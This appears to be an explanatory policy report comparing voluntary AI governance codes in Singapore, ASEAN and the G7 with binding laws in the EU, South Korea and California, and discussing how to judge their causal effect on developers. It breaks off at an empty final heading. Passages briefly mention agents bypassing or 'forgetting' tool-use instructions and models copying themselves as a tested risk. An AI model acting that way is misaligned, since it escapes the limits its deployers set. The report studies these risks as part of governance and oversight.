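# Voluntary AI codes and binding rules: how each changes what developers do

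## The codes, the laws and how their effects can be told apart

Governments use two kinds of instrument to influence how companies build and use artificial intelligence (AI). A voluntary code is a published set of practices that no law obliges a company to follow and that carries no legal penalty of its own. A binding regime is a law or regulation that imposes duties, gives a body the power to enforce them and sets penalties for breaking them. Both apply to developers (companies that train AI models) and deployers (organisations that use or sell a system built on a model, often one that another company trained). Most recent instruments concern frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time.

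The codes and the laws cover many of the same practices: testing models for dangerous capabilities, telling the public something about the results, reporting incidents and making someone inside the company responsible. It remains unclear whether a legal duty makes companies more likely to do these things. A list of signatories cannot settle the question, because a company may sign a code and not keep its promises, or keep them for reasons unrelated to the code.

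### Four voluntary codes and three laws

Singapore's model frameworks are national guidance. The Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), the country's privacy regulator, released the first in January 2019 and revised it a year later. The revised version, the *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), advises organisations that deploy AI at scale on internal governance, human involvement in decisions, data and model management, and communication with the people affected. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit that the government set up, published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024), which extends the advice to developers and covers nine areas, from data quality to incident reporting. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a January announcement from the digital ministry, MDDI, introduces a further framework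 for organisations that deploy AI agents, systems that take actions on a user's behalf.

The *Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*, published in 2024 by the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), is the only one of the four codes that is regional in the strict sense. It is for organisations in the region that design, develop or deploy "traditional" AI, roughly systems that predict or classify and do not generate text or images. Its four parts have the same headings as the four areas of Singapore's 2020 framework.

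The other two codes are international. On 30 October 2023 the G7, a group of large industrial democracies, issued the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, a list of eleven actions for developers of the most advanced systems. The actions include testing systems before release, reporting publicly on what they can and cannot do, and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

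The second is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the text in a public database of AI policy, lists the sixteen companies that first agreed. MLex (2025) reported that four more, Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai, had joined by February 2025. Each company promised to publish a safety framework stating which severe risks it tests for, the level of capability or risk at which it acts (the threshold), and what it does then. Each also promised that, in the extreme, it would not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below its threshold.

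The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the broadest of the laws. It covers developers and deployers across the economy, and their duties increase with the risk of the use. Developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can serve many tasks, have separate duties, which are heaviest for models with "systemic risk" as the Act defines it. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the rules on GPAI models.

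South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect in January 2026. Companies that offer AI in South Korea must tell users when they are dealing with generative AI and must manage risk in "high-impact" uses such as health care. Developers of the largest models also have safety duties.

California's SB 53 is narrower than either. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper's briefing *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a short report with each new model and tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days. A developer with annual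 revenue above $500 million must also write, publish and comply with a safety framework. New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### Binding as a matter of degree

Political scientists and lawyers who study treaties have found it more useful to treat legal force as a matter of degree than to draw a line between codes and binding laws. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, split it into three dimensions. Obligation means that a rule legally binds the actor and subjects the actor's conduct to scrutiny by the legal system. Precision means that the rule states unambiguously what the actor must do. Delegation means that third parties, such as courts or agencies, have authority to interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes and sometimes make further rules.

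The three can vary independently. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere is binding and quite precise, yet the parties delegated almost no authority to anyone. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an East–West agreement on security, is moderately precise and explicitly non-binding. Abbott and colleagues had agreements between states in mind. Applied to the AI instruments, their scale gives roughly these grades:

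| Instrument | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's model frameworks | Low: guidance | Moderate: practical measures and a self-assessment guide, which each organisation tailors to its own risks | Low: organisations assess themselves |
| ASEAN guide | Low: guidance | Low to moderate: seven principles, with a template for assessing risk | Low: no body applies it to companies |
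| Hiroshima code | Low: guidance | Low: eleven broad actions, many qualified by "as appropriate" | Low: the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, collects reports but cannot penalise anyone |
| Seoul commitments | Low in law, though named companies made the promise in public | Moderate: a deadline for publication, but each company sets its own thresholds | Low: no outside body rules on a breach |
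| South Korea's AI Basic Act | High | Moderate: the government fills in detail by decree | Moderate to high: a ministry can investigate, order corrections and impose fines |
| California's SB 53 | High | High on deadlines and reports, low on how safe a model must be | Moderate: only the Attorney General can sue for the penalties |
| EU AI Act | High | Moderate: broad duties, with detail in guidelines and a code of practice | High: the AI Office and the courts interpret and enforce |

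The middle column is the least useful for telling codes from laws. SB 53 specifies exactly when a developer must report but lets the developer decide which level of risk is too high. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, a forum post on the state's legislation, notes that California law sets no substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release. A large developer must comply with its own framework, so its duty is only as precise as that framework, and a vague one leaves it less to breach.

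Vagueness matters more where delegation is low. According to Abbott and colleagues, when no court or agency has the authority to interpret an imprecise rule, those it governs usually interpret it themselves. A company that reads "as appropriate" in the Hiroshima code can therefore decide what the phrase means. The EU's broad duties differ because the AI Office and the courts can interpret them in ways the company dislikes.

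Precision alone does not make a rule strict, however. Abbott and colleagues give the example of motorists who normally drive at 50 miles per hour. A sign telling them to drive slowly may slow them down, but a precise limit of 55 will not. Similarly, an exact duty to publish a document that every large developer already publishes would not change what those developers do.

The scale also doesn't measure the size of penalties. SB 53, South Korea's law and the EU Act all score high on obligation, but their maximum fines differ so much that a finance director would be unlikely to treat them alike. SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the annual revenue at which a company first counts as large. South Korea's is 30 million won, about $20,000. The EU Act's fine for a general-purpose model can reach 3% of worldwide turnover.

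Abbott and colleagues deliberately left compliance out of their definition of legalisation. If they had counted only obeyed rules as highly legalised, nobody could have used the concept to ask whether legalisation increases obedience. For the same reason, the grades here describe the instruments and not what companies did.

### How a code without penalties could change conduct

A code can work just by providing information. Many deployers have no specialist in AI risk, and a regulator's template and worked examples may change what they do by showing them how to manage that risk. The PDPC describes its framework as turning ethical principles into practices that an organisation can implement. This route is plausible for a bank or a hospital, but much less so for a frontier developer, which generally knows more about testing its models than the officials who drafted the code.

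Reputational pressure works on companies that already know what to do. When a named company makes a public promise, journalists, employees and rivals can hold it to that promise. The Seoul commitments, which list their signatories, rely heavily on this pressure. It requires someone outside the company who can notice a breach, and it penalises only companies that made a promise.

Customers and investors can add financial pressure. The AI Verify Foundation proposes third-party testing and disclosure modelled on food labels, so that buyers can compare products' safety measures. If hospitals buy only labelled systems, developers have a commercial reason to earn the label. Similarly, a company that follows the PDPC's framework will find it easier to show that it handled data responsibly under Singapore's existing privacy law. Both incentives depend on buyers or officials reading the evidence and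 acting on it.

Companies also watch one another. When several of them answer the same questions in public, a thin answer stands out, and the company that gave it may write a better one next time. The OECD has published company reports on the Hiroshima code since 2025. According to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline by the civil-society group CAIDP, 25 organisations had filed one by 4 May 2026. Comparison may also lead a company to do less if it learns that it does more than the others.

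The last way a voluntary code can change what developers do is through the prospect of law. The G7 asked organisations to follow the Hiroshima actions "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches", presenting the code as a step towards regulation. A company might comply to prepare for a law or to persuade legislators that none is needed. Both motives require a credible threat of legislation. California currently has one. Its attorney general, the only official who can seek penalties under SB 53, has joined a state senator in introducing a bill to slow AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026).

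### The problem of cause

If a company signed the Seoul commitments, published a safety framework and tested its models as the framework says, judging whether the commitments changed its conduct still requires estimating what it would have done without them. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023 and OpenAI followed in December, both before the Seoul summit. The legislative findings in California's SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, state that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry practice voluntarily, but that not all developers reported consistently or sufficiently. If the law has changed conduct, the change is more likely to show in the developers that lagged behind and in the details than in the number of frameworks.

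Comparing companies that signed a code with those that did not can greatly overstate the code's effect. Suppose that ten of twenty developers test every model for dangerous capabilities before release, and a government publishes a code that asks for such tests. Eight of the companies that already test sign it because they already comply, and two of the others sign for the publicity. No company changes what it does. A researcher who later compares the groups finds that 8 of the 10 signatories test their models, against 2 of the 10 non-signatories. This gap of 60 percentage points is entirely a selection effect, because the companies that already tested were more likely to sign.

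Checking past behaviour would reveal the mistake here, since 8 of the 10 signatories tested before the code existed. The choice of start date can also mislead. Suppose a parliament now passes a law that makes the tests compulsory in two years. Six of the ten companies that do not test start early to be ready, and the other four wait for the deadline. An analyst who measures from the day the law takes effect sees the number of testing companies rise from 16 to 20 and credits the law with only four. The analyst credits the voluntary code with the other six, because it was the only measure in force when they started, although the law caused all ten to test. This anticipation effect makes laws look weaker and codes look stronger than they are.

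Real cases are messier, partly because the drafters of codes consult the companies. MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026) reports that Singapore revised its framework for AI agents in May 2026 with feedback from more than 60 companies. A close match between a code and what companies do may therefore mean that officials wrote down existing practice. If a company follows a code because it expects a statute, the effect can't be neatly divided between the two, since the prospect of law motivates the company to follow steps set out in the code.

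A convincing comparison would need to measure conduct, such as whether a company ran a test and delayed a release over the result, starting before anyone expected the rule. It would also need similar companies that the rule did not cover. Frontier developers just below SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold don't have to publish a framework, but they are of limited use as a comparison group because few companies are near the threshold, and one that is growing fast will prepare to comply before crossing it.

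The small number of developers limits any such study. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compared six arrangements for governing AI, including the EU Act and the voluntary commitments of frontier developers, and concluded that six cases can suggest patterns but not establish causes. The arrangements for the most capable systems scored worst on several counts. Rost could not tell whether this was due to the systems' capability or to the arrangements' weak design, which the developers had chosen themselves in the voluntary case.

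With so few companies, the better evidence probably comes from practices that only one code or law requires. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, by default every three months. If a company first made such assessments when this requirement took effect, that would be fairly good evidence that the law caused the change, provided that no other rule, incident or customer had prompted it. The company's stated reasons and internal records could strengthen the case.

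Outsiders will often lack that evidence, even under a binding regime. California keeps the internal-use summaries confidential. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that the state's model reports are public, whereas developers make similar disclosures under the EU Act directly to regulators. The public can see only disclosed compliance, the public evidence that a company kept a promise, and this can differ from what the company did in private. A European duty could therefore change a developer's conduct considerably and leave less public evidence than a Californian duty that changed very little.

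## Singapore's model frameworks and the ASEAN guide

A company that follows Singapore's AI guidance does not have to report to anyone, so most of the changes it makes stay inside the company. The same is true of ASEAN's regional guide, which is based largely on Singapore's method. Officials and companies have described the method in detail, but there is little public evidence on how many companies use it or what they would have done without it.

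### How much control a person keeps

Singapore's 2020 framework centres on how much control a person should keep over an AI system. A company estimates how likely the system is to harm someone and how severe the harm would be, then chooses one of three arrangements. With a "human in the loop", the system only makes recommendations, as when software predicts a medical condition and a doctor makes the diagnosis. With a "human over the loop", the system acts while a person supervises and can take over, like the driver of a partly self-driving car. With a "human out of the loop", it acts alone, which may be fine for recommending products in an online shop. These examples come from ASEAN, whose 2024 guide uses the same assessment and arrangements.

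The guide puts no numbers on likelihood or severity, because what counts as harm varies by sector. Two hospitals could therefore assess the same product differently and both follow the guidance. ASEAN suggests considering factors such as whether the harm is reversible and whether human review is feasible, which it is not in high-speed trading. It also warns that a reviewer who is used to clicking "approve" may miss the occasional error.

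The PDPC published a companion questionnaire, the Implementation and Self-Assessment Guide for Organisations (ISAGO), in January 2020 to help companies apply the framework. ASEAN adapted it into the risk template at the back of the regional guide. The template has 39 questions, 23 of them about data and the running of the system. One is whether the company will test the system on different demographic groups, and another is whether an independent team will try to reproduce the results from the company's documentation. Each question has a space for the answer and a column for suggestions, which contains only "N.A." for three questions, including whether the data is up to date.

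The template produces no score, and the company does not send its answers to anyone. A "no" answer has consequences only if someone inside the company decides it should. The exercise can still help if nobody was previously responsible for the question, and ASEAN notes that a written assessment is useful if a customer later challenges the company. But a company could also fill in the template after making all its decisions, and the finished document would look much the same.

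### From self-assessment to outside tests

AI Verify, a software toolkit that Singapore launched in 2022 and later made open source, adds some measurement. According to ASEAN, it runs technical tests for explainability, fairness and robustness. A fairness test, for example, checks whether a system produces different outcomes for men and women. For transparency, security, accountability, data governance and human-centricity, the toolkit has only process checks, which rely on the company's account of its own procedures. AI Verify sets no pass mark, so a company that finds a gap between two groups must decide how large a gap is acceptable.

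Generative AI is harder to test this way because a chatbot can give many acceptable answers to one question. The AI Verify Foundation and its parent agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), began a pilot in February 2025 to learn what the third-party testing in Singapore's 2024 framework would involve. They paired 17 organisations that deploy generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms, according to the foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025). About half of the 33 were Singaporean. Each application had to be in use or intended for use, and an outside firm had to test the whole application, not just the underlying model.

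Each deployer chose which risks mattered most. Inaccurate answers were the most common choice, and breaches of existing rules for the deployer's industry were also common. Testers of Changi Airport's chatbot measured how often it refused questions it should have answered. The testing firm Resaro took 100 ordinary queries for an anti-money-laundering assistant and introduced missing values and errors to see how they affected its responses. Testers of a tool that screens job candidates compared outcomes by sex, by race and by the two combined. New York City's law on automated hiring tools requires the same three comparisons, so a binding rule elsewhere may well have shaped this voluntary test.

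The Foundation reported that testers rarely used off-the-shelf benchmarks, except to check the content safety of public-facing applications. No deployer already had the right test data, so people had to write it or generate it with AI. Most testers used language models to grade the answers, which saves labour but needs human checking.

The report does not show that the 17 applications became safer. IMDA and the Foundation "sought no access to the actual results", so readers cannot tell how many applications failed a test or how many deployers fixed a fault. Sixteen of the applications were already live, seven of them with a limited group of users, so in most cases the tests came too late to delay a launch.

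The pilot became an ongoing scheme in July 2025. Each round of testing lasts up to three months and ends in a published case study or report, according to the OECD policy database entry *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). Participants receive no regulatory approval, and the scheme does not cover the foundation models that the applications run on. An application qualifies only if testing it would add to what the Foundation and IMDA already know. This rule is sensible for learning how to test, but it makes the published cases a poor sample of ordinary practice.

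The range of risks has grown since the pilot. According to AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, IMDA's voluntary Starter Kit for testing covered four at that time: hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to adversarial attack. The *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* entry adds effects on safety and health, lack of human oversight and breaches of regulation.

Participants in the pilot asked for agreed standards on what to test and how, and for a way to accredit testers. Singapore has started on both. EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) reports that the digital minister, Josephine Teo, announced an accreditation programme on 18 May, due to launch by the third quarter of the year. According to The Edge Singapore, testing firms will have to show that they are technically competent, financially sustainable and able to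 do what they claim. Six of the seven firms that expressed early interest had been testers in the pilot.

Singapore has also proposed an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for benchmarking generative AI and for red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* describes the standard as building on AI Verify, the Starter Kit and the sandbox, with the aim of making results easier to reproduce and compare. That would make test reports more useful to buyers, though deployers would still not have to commission them.

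Few companies have tested their products through the official scheme so far. The Edge Singapore counts 30 applications in 14 sectors since February 2025. If that includes the pilot's 17, as the start date implies, the scheme added about 13 in roughly its first year after the pilot. Other companies may test their products without joining, and the count does not include them.

### One company's path from risk to control

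An agent that can change a database or make a payment may do harm before anyone reads its output, which makes human control more urgent. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) advises deployers to limit an agent's powers in advance, make people accountable for it, build in technical controls and tests, and inform and train its users. The May revision, which IMDA updated again on 5 June, added material on risks from agents interacting with one another, further factors for assessing risk, and more than a dozen company case studies.

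The framework is most specific about how to limit what an agent can do. A company can instruct an agent in plain language not to use a tool, or it can configure the system so that the agent cannot call the tool. IMDA generally prefers configuring the system, especially for high-risk actions, because an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction. For OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant agent that came with few security controls, IMDA similarly advises companies to enforce human approval through the system where they can, and to keep the agent off devices that hold sensitive data.

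Dayos, a Singapore-based company that sells business automation software, contributed a case study covering its risk assessment and controls. The company replaced its own IT help-desk software with an agent that reads each request and either resolves it or passes it to a person. Before launch, Dayos scored every type of request on three questions: how bad a mistake would be, whether the company could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It then used the scores to sort the request types into three tiers.

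The lowest tier holds 60% of requests, such as password resets. The agent proposes a solution and the user confirms it or objects, with no engineer involved, though a reviewer later audits a sample. The middle tier, 30% of requests, includes failed connections between software systems. The agent can investigate these and propose a fix, but a qualified engineer has to approve it before the agent carries it out. The agent does not work on the remaining 10%, which includes security changes and releasing new software into live use.

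The assessment kept a tenth of requests away from the agent and required an engineer's approval for another three tenths. Some of the scoring is open to question, though. Dayos puts access requests in the lowest tier, where it describes every action as reversible. But revoking someone's access does not undo what they read while they had it, and IMDA lists access to sensitive data as a factor that makes failures more serious. Dayos may have a rule for sensitive cases, but it does not mention one in its account.

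The account is also more precise about savings than safety. Retiring the old software took 45 days and cut licensing costs by $121,000 a year. Dayos gives no error rate, audit findings or figure for how often engineers rejected the agent's proposals. IMDA recommends that companies track the rejection rate, since a low rate can be a sign that reviewers are approving everything.

Dayos also does not claim that the framework led it to create the tiers. Its three questions resemble factors that IMDA and ASEAN recommend, but a company worried about giving an agent access to its IT systems could easily have come up with them on its own. IMDA gathers case studies through an open call for examples of responsible deployment. A company whose agent had deleted a customer database would be unlikely to volunteer, so the cases are self-selected and cannot show how common good practice is.

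### The ASEAN guide and its examples

ASEAN's 2024 guide illustrates its four parts with examples from six organisations. Aboitiz, a Philippine conglomerate, requires a management committee to vet all AI-related processes and decisions. It assesses risk before development and again before deployment.

Gojek, an Indonesian app for transport, deliveries and payments, uses AI to decide which customers receive promotions. Before deploying a new version of the model, Gojek runs it on a fixed set of data and checks that the outputs vary by no more than a set threshold. It then monitors the live model for falling accuracy. UCARE.AI, a Singaporean start-up, predicts patients' hospital bills. Two data scientists each build a model for the same problem, and medical advisers check the outputs before the client receives the model. Its predictions before admission were 82% accurate in four Singapore hospitals.

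The regional guide cannot have caused these practices, because the companies had adopted them before ASEAN published the accounts. UCARE.AI's account does suggest, however, that Singapore's national framework influenced at least one small developer. It describes the company as turning to that framework and aligning its practices with it to win trust in its product, but it does not separate what UCARE.AI changed from what it was already doing.

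ASEAN also proposed a compendium of further examples, arguing that inclusion would help companies promote themselves as responsible and that others would then want to follow. The compendium could work as an incentive, but as evidence it would have the same weakness as IMDA's case studies, because it would attract the companies with the most to show.

The ASEAN guide has no signatories, no reporting process and no body that monitors companies. A researcher studying its effect would have no list of adopters to start from. The Hiroshima code, by contrast, has public reporting through the OECD. ASEAN proposed a working group of member states, and MDDI states that Singapore now leads an ASEAN working group on AI governance. The tasks ASEAN suggested for such a group include developing tools, supporting training and updating the guidance, but not checking what companies do.

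ASEAN extended the guide to generative AI in 2025, this time writing for policymakers. The *Expanded ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics – Generative AI* makes recommendations in the same nine areas as Singapore's 2024 framework, including incident reporting, testing, security and tracing where content came from. Its four examples are an internal programme at the consultancy Accenture, the AI Verify Foundation's testing project Moonshot, and two language models, Vietnam's PhoGPT and Thailand's ThaiLLM. Since the recommendations are for governments, most companies would notice a difference only if a government acted on them.

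### Mostly deployers

Singapore and ASEAN write their guidance mainly for deployers, which suits a region where many companies build products on American or Chinese models. Organisations in Southeast Asia also train models, such as PhoGPT and ThaiLLM, but these serve national languages and are much less capable than frontier models. ASEAN describes the risks of the most advanced models as "not widespread in ASEAN at this time" and leaves them for future consideration. But the place where a model is trained is a weak reason for delay, because people in the region can use models from anywhere and be harmed by their misuse.

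Large developers take part in Singapore's work, usually in connection with particular products. Tencent, which trains its own models, contributed a case study on its coding assistant, CodeBuddy. By default, the assistant can read files freely but needs a person's approval to edit them or run commands. Google worked with three Singaporean agencies on a separate trial of AI agents. The trial began in August 2025, and its outcome was published in May 2026. Rajah & Tann Asia's *AI Agents Sandbox* (2026) describes the trial's aim as understanding how agents operate in real settings. Both exercises are useful, but a developer can take part in either without promising to test its next model for dangerous capabilities or to withhold the model if it fails.

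Advice to deployers can still influence developers through purchasing. IMDA recommends that companies ask suppliers how an agent handles data and request security features such as a log of the tools it has used. If the supplier cannot provide them, IMDA advises the company to consider an alternative or give the agent less to do. The drug company MSD applies a version of this by confining the agents in its suppliers' software to that software by default. A supplier that wants its agent to do more therefore has a reason to satisfy MSD first. With 75,000 employees, MSD can bargain, but a small firm that buys the same product off the shelf probably has to accept it as sold.

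### The case for light guidance

The governments' first argument for voluntary guidance is that they can revise it quickly. MDDI describes Singapore's approach as putting guardrails in place while leaving space for innovation, and it calls the agentic framework a living document. IMDA revised that framework within four months, while the EU's AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of guidance, because a law can also leave technical detail to documents that officials update quickly, as the EU and South Korea do. Quick revision also achieves little if the companies that most need the advice ignore it.

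Cost is a better argument for voluntary guidance. ASEAN acknowledges that a dedicated ethics board may be too much for a small company and suggests concentrating on the risks the board was meant to manage. A uniform legal duty could impose the same paperwork on a start-up as on a bank, but legislators can exempt small companies or concentrate on risky uses. A biased hiring tool harms the applicants it rejects just as much when a small company built it. Voluntary guidance can also put careful companies at a disadvantage, because they pay for tests that careless competitors skip.

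The third argument is that a guide can give ASEAN's members common terms and methods without requiring every parliament to pass the same law. Members differ widely in wealth, law and digital development, so this would help companies that operate in several of them. But a guide cannot stop members from setting their own rules, and some have begun to legislate.

Any verdict on Singapore's approach also depends on its goals. The pilot's stated goals were to develop testing norms, lay the foundations of a market for outside testing and inform the design of testing tools. AI Verify Foundation presents better testing as a way to get generative AI adopted at scale. None of these goals was to achieve a measured fall in failures or harm. Singapore has made visible progress toward the goals it set, with a testing kit, a proposed international standard and a group of specialist firms.

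### From guidance to supervision and law

In finance, similar expectations can gain force without a new AI statute. In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), which regulates the country's banks and insurers, proposed guidelines on managing AI risk. Boards and senior managers would oversee that risk, and each institution would keep an inventory of its AI uses, assess how much each one matters and apply controls to match. Much of this resembles the 2020 framework.

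MAS, however, supervises the companies its guidelines cover. The guidelines are not law, and ignoring one does not in itself bring a fine, but MAS considers how well an institution follows them when it assesses that institution's risk. Its inspectors can also ask to see the inventory. In the terms Abbott and colleagues use for treaties, obligation is still fairly low, but delegation is much higher than under the general frameworks. A bank therefore has a practical reason to comply that an online retailer lacks.

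This makes Singapore's case studies harder to interpret. IMDA presents the bank OCBC as an example of limiting what agents can do. OCBC's private-banking arm uses AI agents to draft memos on where a customer's wealth came from, and people check the work and make the decisions. But Singapore's money-laundering rules already require banks to establish the source of wealth of higher-risk customers, and MAS holds banks accountable for mistakes, so OCBC would have had good reason to keep people in charge even if IMDA had published nothing.

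Vietnam's National Assembly went further, passing a general AI law in December 2025 that took effect in March 2026. The law divides systems into high, medium and low risk and requires high-risk systems to undergo a conformity assessment, which checks them against set requirements. The ASEAN guide also has three levels of risk, and ASEAN encourages governments to refer to it when they make policy.

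That resemblance is weak evidence that parts of Vietnam's law were borrowed from the ASEAN guide. The EU's AI Act also grades systems by risk, and conformity assessment, which the guide does not require, is a standard part of European product law. The guide draws on the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines and on UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, so it and Vietnam's law may look alike partly because both have European sources. The document that most clearly derives from the guide is still its 2025 expansion, which is also voluntary.

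Other ASEAN members were at earlier stages when Vietnam acted. Thailand consulted on principles for an AI law in 2025, and Malaysia's government was preparing a bill. Either country could take its definitions and risk levels from the ASEAN guide, which would make it easier for companies that already use the template to comply. But the guide offers no model for the parts that would make such a law binding, such as inspection powers and penalties.

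## The Hiroshima code of conduct and reporting to the OECD

Unlike the ASEAN guide, the G7's Hiroshima code has a public register that shows which companies reported and what they wrote. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the register but does not check whether the answers are true.

### The eleven actions

Two of the code's eleven actions deal directly with risk. They call for developers to test for risks and reduce them before release, using outside testers as well as their own, and to keep watching for misuse and vulnerabilities once a system is in use. The G7 lists risks for testers to consider "as appropriate", including models that copy themselves, offensive hacking, and help with building chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

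Three of the code's actions concern information. A developer should publish a report on every significant new release, with details of its safety evaluations and red-teaming results. It should share what it learns about incidents and dangerous capabilities with other companies, governments and researchers. It should also disclose its policies for managing risk.

Another three ask developers to secure model weights against theft, including by insiders, to use watermarks or similar methods to identify AI-generated content, and to protect personal data and copyrighted work. The remaining three ask them to prioritize safety research, build AI for problems such as climate change and disease, and help write technical standards. A large developer would find these last three hard to breach, since it can nearly always point to a research project or a seat on a standards committee.

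The code comes closest to a prohibition in its introduction, which states that organisations should not develop or deploy systems in ways that "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights". The G7 doesn't define "substantial", so each developer has to interpret it, as with "as appropriate".

### How the reporting works

In 2024 the G7 governments asked the OECD to find a way to monitor the code. Businesses, academics and civil-society groups contributed to a draft questionnaire, and 20 organisations in ten countries tested it that summer, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a review of the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) for the Brookings Institution, found that fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that drafted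 the questionnaire had filed a report.

The OECD launched the reporting framework on 7 February 2025. Organisations can report if they are based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that has adopted the OECD's recommendation on AI. The original questionnaire, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 questions in seven sections. One is a plain yes-or-no question about whether the organisation uses incident reports to help identify risks. The others have an open field with no set length.

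The OECD's questions are about the organisation as a whole. A company that only describes its testing programme in its answers therefore does not fulfil the code's third action, which requires it to publish the results for each major model.

Each company confirms that its answers are accurate. According to the OECD's rules for participants, *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff then check that the company is eligible, that it answered every question and that its links work, but they do not assess the substance of its answers. The OECD then publishes the report in full and lists the company, with its logo, under a "HAIP Brand" that it says is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance.

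The only consequence of not reporting is that a company is not listed. Companies that report are listed even if their answers are vague or they mark sections "not applicable". The IT services company TELUS Digital marked several sections "not applicable", saying it does not deploy advanced AI systems, and the OECD published its report with the others.

The OECD can remove a company from the list if it goes more than a year without reporting, ignores a request for more information, gives false information or acts in a way that contradicts its report. The first two are easy to detect. The rules don't assign anyone to check for the other two, so the OECD would probably depend on a journalist, a rival or an employee to expose them.

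### Who reported and who did not

Thirteen companies pledged to take part at the launch, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code*. Twelve did so in April 2025, and the thirteenth, Amazon, had its report published at the end of October, more than six months after the deadline. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* announced the first 19 reports, including those of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

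TELUS Digital followed in May, bringing the total to 20 reports, which the OECD analysed in a paper that September. Five more arrived between October and December, so the first round ended with 25. The OECD's current introduction to the scheme, *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, gives the impression that the paper covered all 25, but the last five arrived after the paper came out.

By the end of November 2026 the OECD register held another 35 reports. Sixteen came from organisations that had reported in the first round, including Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and apparently Google. Among the 19 newcomers, the Canadian company Cohere is the best-known developer of general-purpose models. Meta and xAI have not reported in either round. No Chinese developer has reported either, though the eligibility rule probably excludes them.

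Pledges predicted participation less well in 2026 than in 2025. When the OECD launched a revised questionnaire in May, it named 55 organisations that had promised to complete it. Six months later, about 20 of them had a new report in the register. Amazon, SoftBank and the French developer Mistral were among those without one. Some may still file, since the OECD accepts reports at any time. Anthropic was not on the list but filed a report.

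Ten of the 19 newcomers are French, and France held the G7 presidency in 2026. Nine of the first 24 reporters were Japanese, and Japan had launched the process during its own presidency. Many organisations probably reported because their government encouraged them to, which would make the register a poor sample of AI companies. A missing report is also weak evidence about conduct, because Meta, for example, could test its models as thoroughly as OpenAI does but see no benefit in telling the OECD.

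### What the OECD found in the first reports

Perset and Fialho Esposito compared the 20 submissions section by section in the OECD's September 2025 paper, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, and described the results as preliminary. Most of what follows comes from *G7 AI transparency reporting*, an OECD summary of the paper.

Organisations described evaluating risks by combining measurements with expert judgement, and many reported red teaming. Developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Larger technology companies had more advanced methods and paid more attention to risks to society as a whole. Common security practices included simulated break-ins, real-time monitoring and "zero-trust" systems, which verify every request, even those from inside the company's network.

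Content authentication was less developed. Most organisations told users when AI was involved, but few apart from some large companies had tools such as watermarks or cryptographic signatures. Companies had generally added AI governance to their existing corporate structures through specialised committees, dedicated teams and board oversight.

All of these findings are based on what companies wrote. The finding on content authentication is probably the most reliable, because companies had no obvious reason to understate what they do. The accounts of red teaming and board oversight are harder to assess, because companies benefit from describing these practices favourably and outsiders can rarely observe them.

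Bogen and colleagues reached a less favourable view after reading 24 reports, surveying 110 people and interviewing some of those involved. They found most answers general and hard to verify. Companies often did not distinguish practices already in use from those they were planning or piloting, and they rarely gave figures, such as error rates, that would show whether a test worked. Bogen and colleagues partly blamed the questionnaire, because many questions took the form "Does your organization do X?", which a company can answer without explaining how.

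The reports were also hard to compare. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one focused on its models. A buyer choosing between two suppliers could end up comparing a corporate policy with a test of one product.

EU law makes it harder to credit the code with the practices in the reports. Hersey (2025) noted in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* that participants emphasised EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI. Some of the practices they reported under the voluntary code may therefore have been preparation for the AI Act.

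### Two answers to the same question

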